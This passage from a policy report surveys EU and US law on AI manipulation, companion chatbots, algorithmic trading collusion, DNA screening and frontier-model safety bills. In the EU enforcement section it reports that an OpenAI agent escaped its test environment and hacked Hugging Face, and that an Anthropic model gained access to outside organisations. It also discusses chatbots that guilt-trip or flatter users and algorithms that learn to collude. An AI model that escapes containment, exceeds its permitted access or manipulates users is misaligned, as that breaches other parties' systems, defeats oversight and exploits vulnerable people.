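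Children have extra protection under a separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To enforce it, an authority doesn't have to prove that the system impaired an informed decision, but it still has to show that significant harm occurred or was likely. The guidelines give the example of a system that simulates emotions to children, encourages unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely, so a lonely adult has to rely on the general ban.

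A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues for reading the bans narrowly, partly because these fines are so large. EU consumer law may be easier to use against the app, since that law bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm.

Political persuasion mostly falls outside Article 5. The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, described as open about its aims and respectful of people's choices. The covert chatbot in the basic-income experiment was not open about its aims, but it is hard to argue that slightly changing someone's opinion about a policy causes anyone significant harm.

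Legislators have since extended Article 5 to other practices. Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026, including one on systems that create non-consensual intimate material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The same amendments postponed duties for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### What the EU asks of frontier developers

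The AI Act also places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can choose to show that they comply by following a code that independent experts drafted. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

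The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers models that help someone strategically distort what people believe or do, where the targets are whole populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. For this risk, as for the other three, a signatory must:

- describe how the harm could come about, and test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art;
- set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached;
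- have qualified outsiders test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed, or a proper search finds nobody suitable;
- send the EU's AI Office a report before release, with the results and at least five random samples from each relevant test;
- go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

OpenAI signed the code in 2025 after dropping persuasion from its own framework. The code requires measurable levels for these four risks, though it lets companies use other criteria for some others. In the EU, OpenAI therefore can't treat manipulation as a problem for society alone.

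The company still chooses the levels and decides what is acceptable, so the code regulates how companies decide more than how persuasive a model may be. Its definition of manipulation also fits election interference better than guilt-tripping one lonely user. However, signatories must consider risks to public mental health and economic security when they look for other systemic risks. A developer that took this seriously would have to consider sycophancy and automated fraud.

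A company must give outside testers access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also can't retaliate against testers who follow the code's rules.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

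Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test models itself. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first test of these powers concerns hacking. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still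 assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers such tests, but the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 say the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Whether the Act applies may depend largely on whether a test that a company meant to contain becomes a real-world test once the agent gets out. The answer will also matter for manipulation, because a model could deceive real people during a test.

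### Companion chatbots in the United States

The State of California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. That could include general-purpose chatbots, because the exemptions cover narrower products, such as customer-service bots and some video-game characters. The operator must:

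- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or urging them into sexual conduct.

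Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law does not ban using guilt or any other tactic to keep people in a conversation. An app could answer a 15-year-old's goodbye with "I'll be so lonely without you" and still comply. The reminder comes only after three hours, and only if the operator knows the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to ask how old users are. Telling people that a companion is an AI may not help much, since most users already know.

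From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as it was weakened.

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a similar suicide protocol. It extends to users of all ages the three-hourly reminder that the companion is not human, but it doesn't ban manipulative goodbyes.

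Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, comes closest to closing that gap. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. The bill sets a start date of January 2027, and adults would still have no such protection.

Opponents of stricter rules worry about cutting young people off from useful technology. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a tougher bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified harms. He argued that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. A ban on specific tactics, such as pressuring users to stay when they try to end a conversation, would avoid much of that problem because chatbots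 can be useful without them.

These laws also leave out flattery. The states suing OpenAI rely on more general law, including rules against misleading consumers.

### Why trading law fits learning algorithms poorly

Collusion is illegal under the US Sherman Act only if it involves a contract, combination or conspiracy, and under EU competition law only if it involves an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. Investigators often prove collusion between people from their messages. Oninvest's *Collusion of robots* points out that coordination between AI traders may leave no such evidence. The simulated traders that learned to hold back never communicated. Each traded less than it could have, which is usually legal for a person too.

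US and EU market abuse laws both target distorted prices but define the offence differently. The main US provisions depend on the defendant's state of mind. The Securities Exchange Act bans trading that moves a price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to trade. The general ban on securities fraud requires intent to deceive, though most courts also accept recklessness. The ban on "spoofing", or placing orders to mislead other traders, requires that the trader intended to cancel the orders.

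Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, trading can count as manipulation if it gives false or misleading signals or secures an abnormal or artificial price, even if nobody intended this. A trader can defend the trading by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with accepted market practice. Intent still matters in criminal cases.

Suppose a firm's trading algorithm learns to pump up a price and then sell to trend followers. An EU regulator could argue that the algorithm's purchases gave a misleading signal. A US regulator would have to prove the firm's intent, and the firm could answer that it only told the algorithm to make money. That defence would be weaker if the firm had seen the pattern in its own tests and kept the algorithm running.

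The EU's approach doesn't solve the problem of algorithms that hold back by trading cautiously. This sends no obvious false signal, and a regulator can't easily order a firm to trade more. Opponents of broader liability can also reasonably object that it might penalize firms for price movements they couldn't have predicted.

The Dutch markets authority (AFM) warned in April 2026, in *Human Involvement and Clear Responsibility Crucial for AI Deployment in Capital Markets*, that AI systems could steer prices by themselves, collude without coordinating, and amplify manipulation on social media. It expects firms to keep their decisions transparent, maintain visible human oversight and make clear who is accountable. It is also strengthening its supervision of algorithmic trading. If a named person is accountable for an algorithm, the regulator can ask whether that person tested and monitored it,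 which is much easier to establish than intent in the software.

US regulators have moved the other way on a related problem. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that guides investors. The rule would have applied to a savings chatbot that promoted the fund with the higher fees. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough, which is consistent with the experiment in which disclosure failed to reduce a bank chatbot's influence.

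Critics, including SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, objected that the proposal's definition of technology covered even ordinary spreadsheets and that existing duties already protected investors. Oninvest reports that the SEC's new leadership withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brokers and advisers must still act in their customers' interest, so a firm whose chatbot misleads customers could be breaking existing rules. The proposal addressed firms steering their own customers and would have done little about collusion.

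The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill in Congress, targets pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. It would help where rivals feed confidential figures into shared software, but it would probably not cover the simulated traders, which learned from public market prices.

Fraud law has fewer gaps, and in the EU, Article 5 adds to it. The guidelines' examples of banned deception include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice in a scam.

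### Biology and the sale of DNA

Making a biological weapon is already a crime in the United States and many other countries. Rules on DNA screening and frontier models are meant to stop people before they make one.

A 2024 White House framework required federally funded laboratories to buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It did not cover private buyers without federal funding, and a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it.

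Proposals would put the duty on suppliers instead. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a 2026 US Senate bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 includes similar duties. A rule for suppliers would cover private buyers too. Critics can object that it would delay legitimate researchers and raise their costs, and that buyers may turn to suppliers in countries without such a rule.

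### California's frontier law leaves out persuasion

*California SB 53* (2025) has covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they release a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

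The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
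- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers biological assistance, unless the model only supplies information that is already public in much the same form. It does not list persuasion, so a model that swung an election with honest or dishonest arguments would not meet it, however many people the model reached.

Some harmful persuasion could still qualify. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", so a fraud that took more than $1 billion would count if a model committed it by itself in one incident. The same fraud probably would not count if a criminal gang directed the model. Deaths among users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged would usually be separate incidents, so they would fall short of the 50-person threshold.

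Market manipulation is also poorly covered. A California State Assembly analysis notes that amendments excluded losses in the value of shares, so a false story that caused billions in stock market losses would not count because of those losses alone.

California's SB 53 lets companies choose their own capability thresholds and gives the state no power to block a model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Bad publicity may deter a company with revenue in the billions more than these penalties do. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

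Both laws may miss capable models that companies train efficiently. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

Opponents of state AI laws argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. President Trump took this view in a December 2025 order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*, the order directs federal agencies to identify state AI laws that obstruct innovation or conflict with federal policy and to challenge them, including in court. The order does not itself repeal any state law.

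### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace this patchwork, but the leading proposals focus on extreme dangers. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Of the four harms, biological weapons are the most likely to meet that test. Manipulation, dependence on a chatbot and most fraud would rarely meet it.

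Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, partly because the people who evaluate models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". The rewrite matters for psychological harm because users would have less protection than they do now if a federal law displaced rules such as SB 243 without replacing them.

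The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

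Halting development could limit future gains in persuasion and biological assistance, but it would do little about a scam or companion app that runs on a small existing model, unless that model had one of the listed traits. The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, would address companion apps more directly by barring companies from offering AI companions to minors.

The table shows the main rules for each harm as of December 2026. All are in force unless marked as proposed.

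| Harm | Rule | Who is bound | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of individuals | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU or uses one professionally | Requires significant harm to individuals |
| Mass persuasion | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies set their own risk levels |
| Psychological harm | California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Allows guilt and flattery |
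| Collusion between algorithms | US and EU competition law | Competing firms | Requires an agreement or coordination |
| Price manipulation | US securities law | Traders and their firms | Usually requires proof of intent or recklessness |
| Price manipulation | EU Market Abuse Regulation | Traders and their firms | May not reach algorithms that merely hold back |
| Biased investment chatbots | SEC proposal of 2023 (withdrawn) | Would have bound brokers and investment advisers | Never took effect |
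| Biological misuse through DNA orders | US and EU screening bills (proposed) | Would bind DNA suppliers | Buyers could use suppliers elsewhere |
| Biological misuse of frontier models | California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The state can't block a model |
| Catastrophic risk | Anthropic's draft federal bill (proposed) | Would bind frontier developers | Blocking a model requires proof of imminent danger |
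| Superintelligent AI | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Would bind developers of advanced AI | May not reach harm from small existing models |
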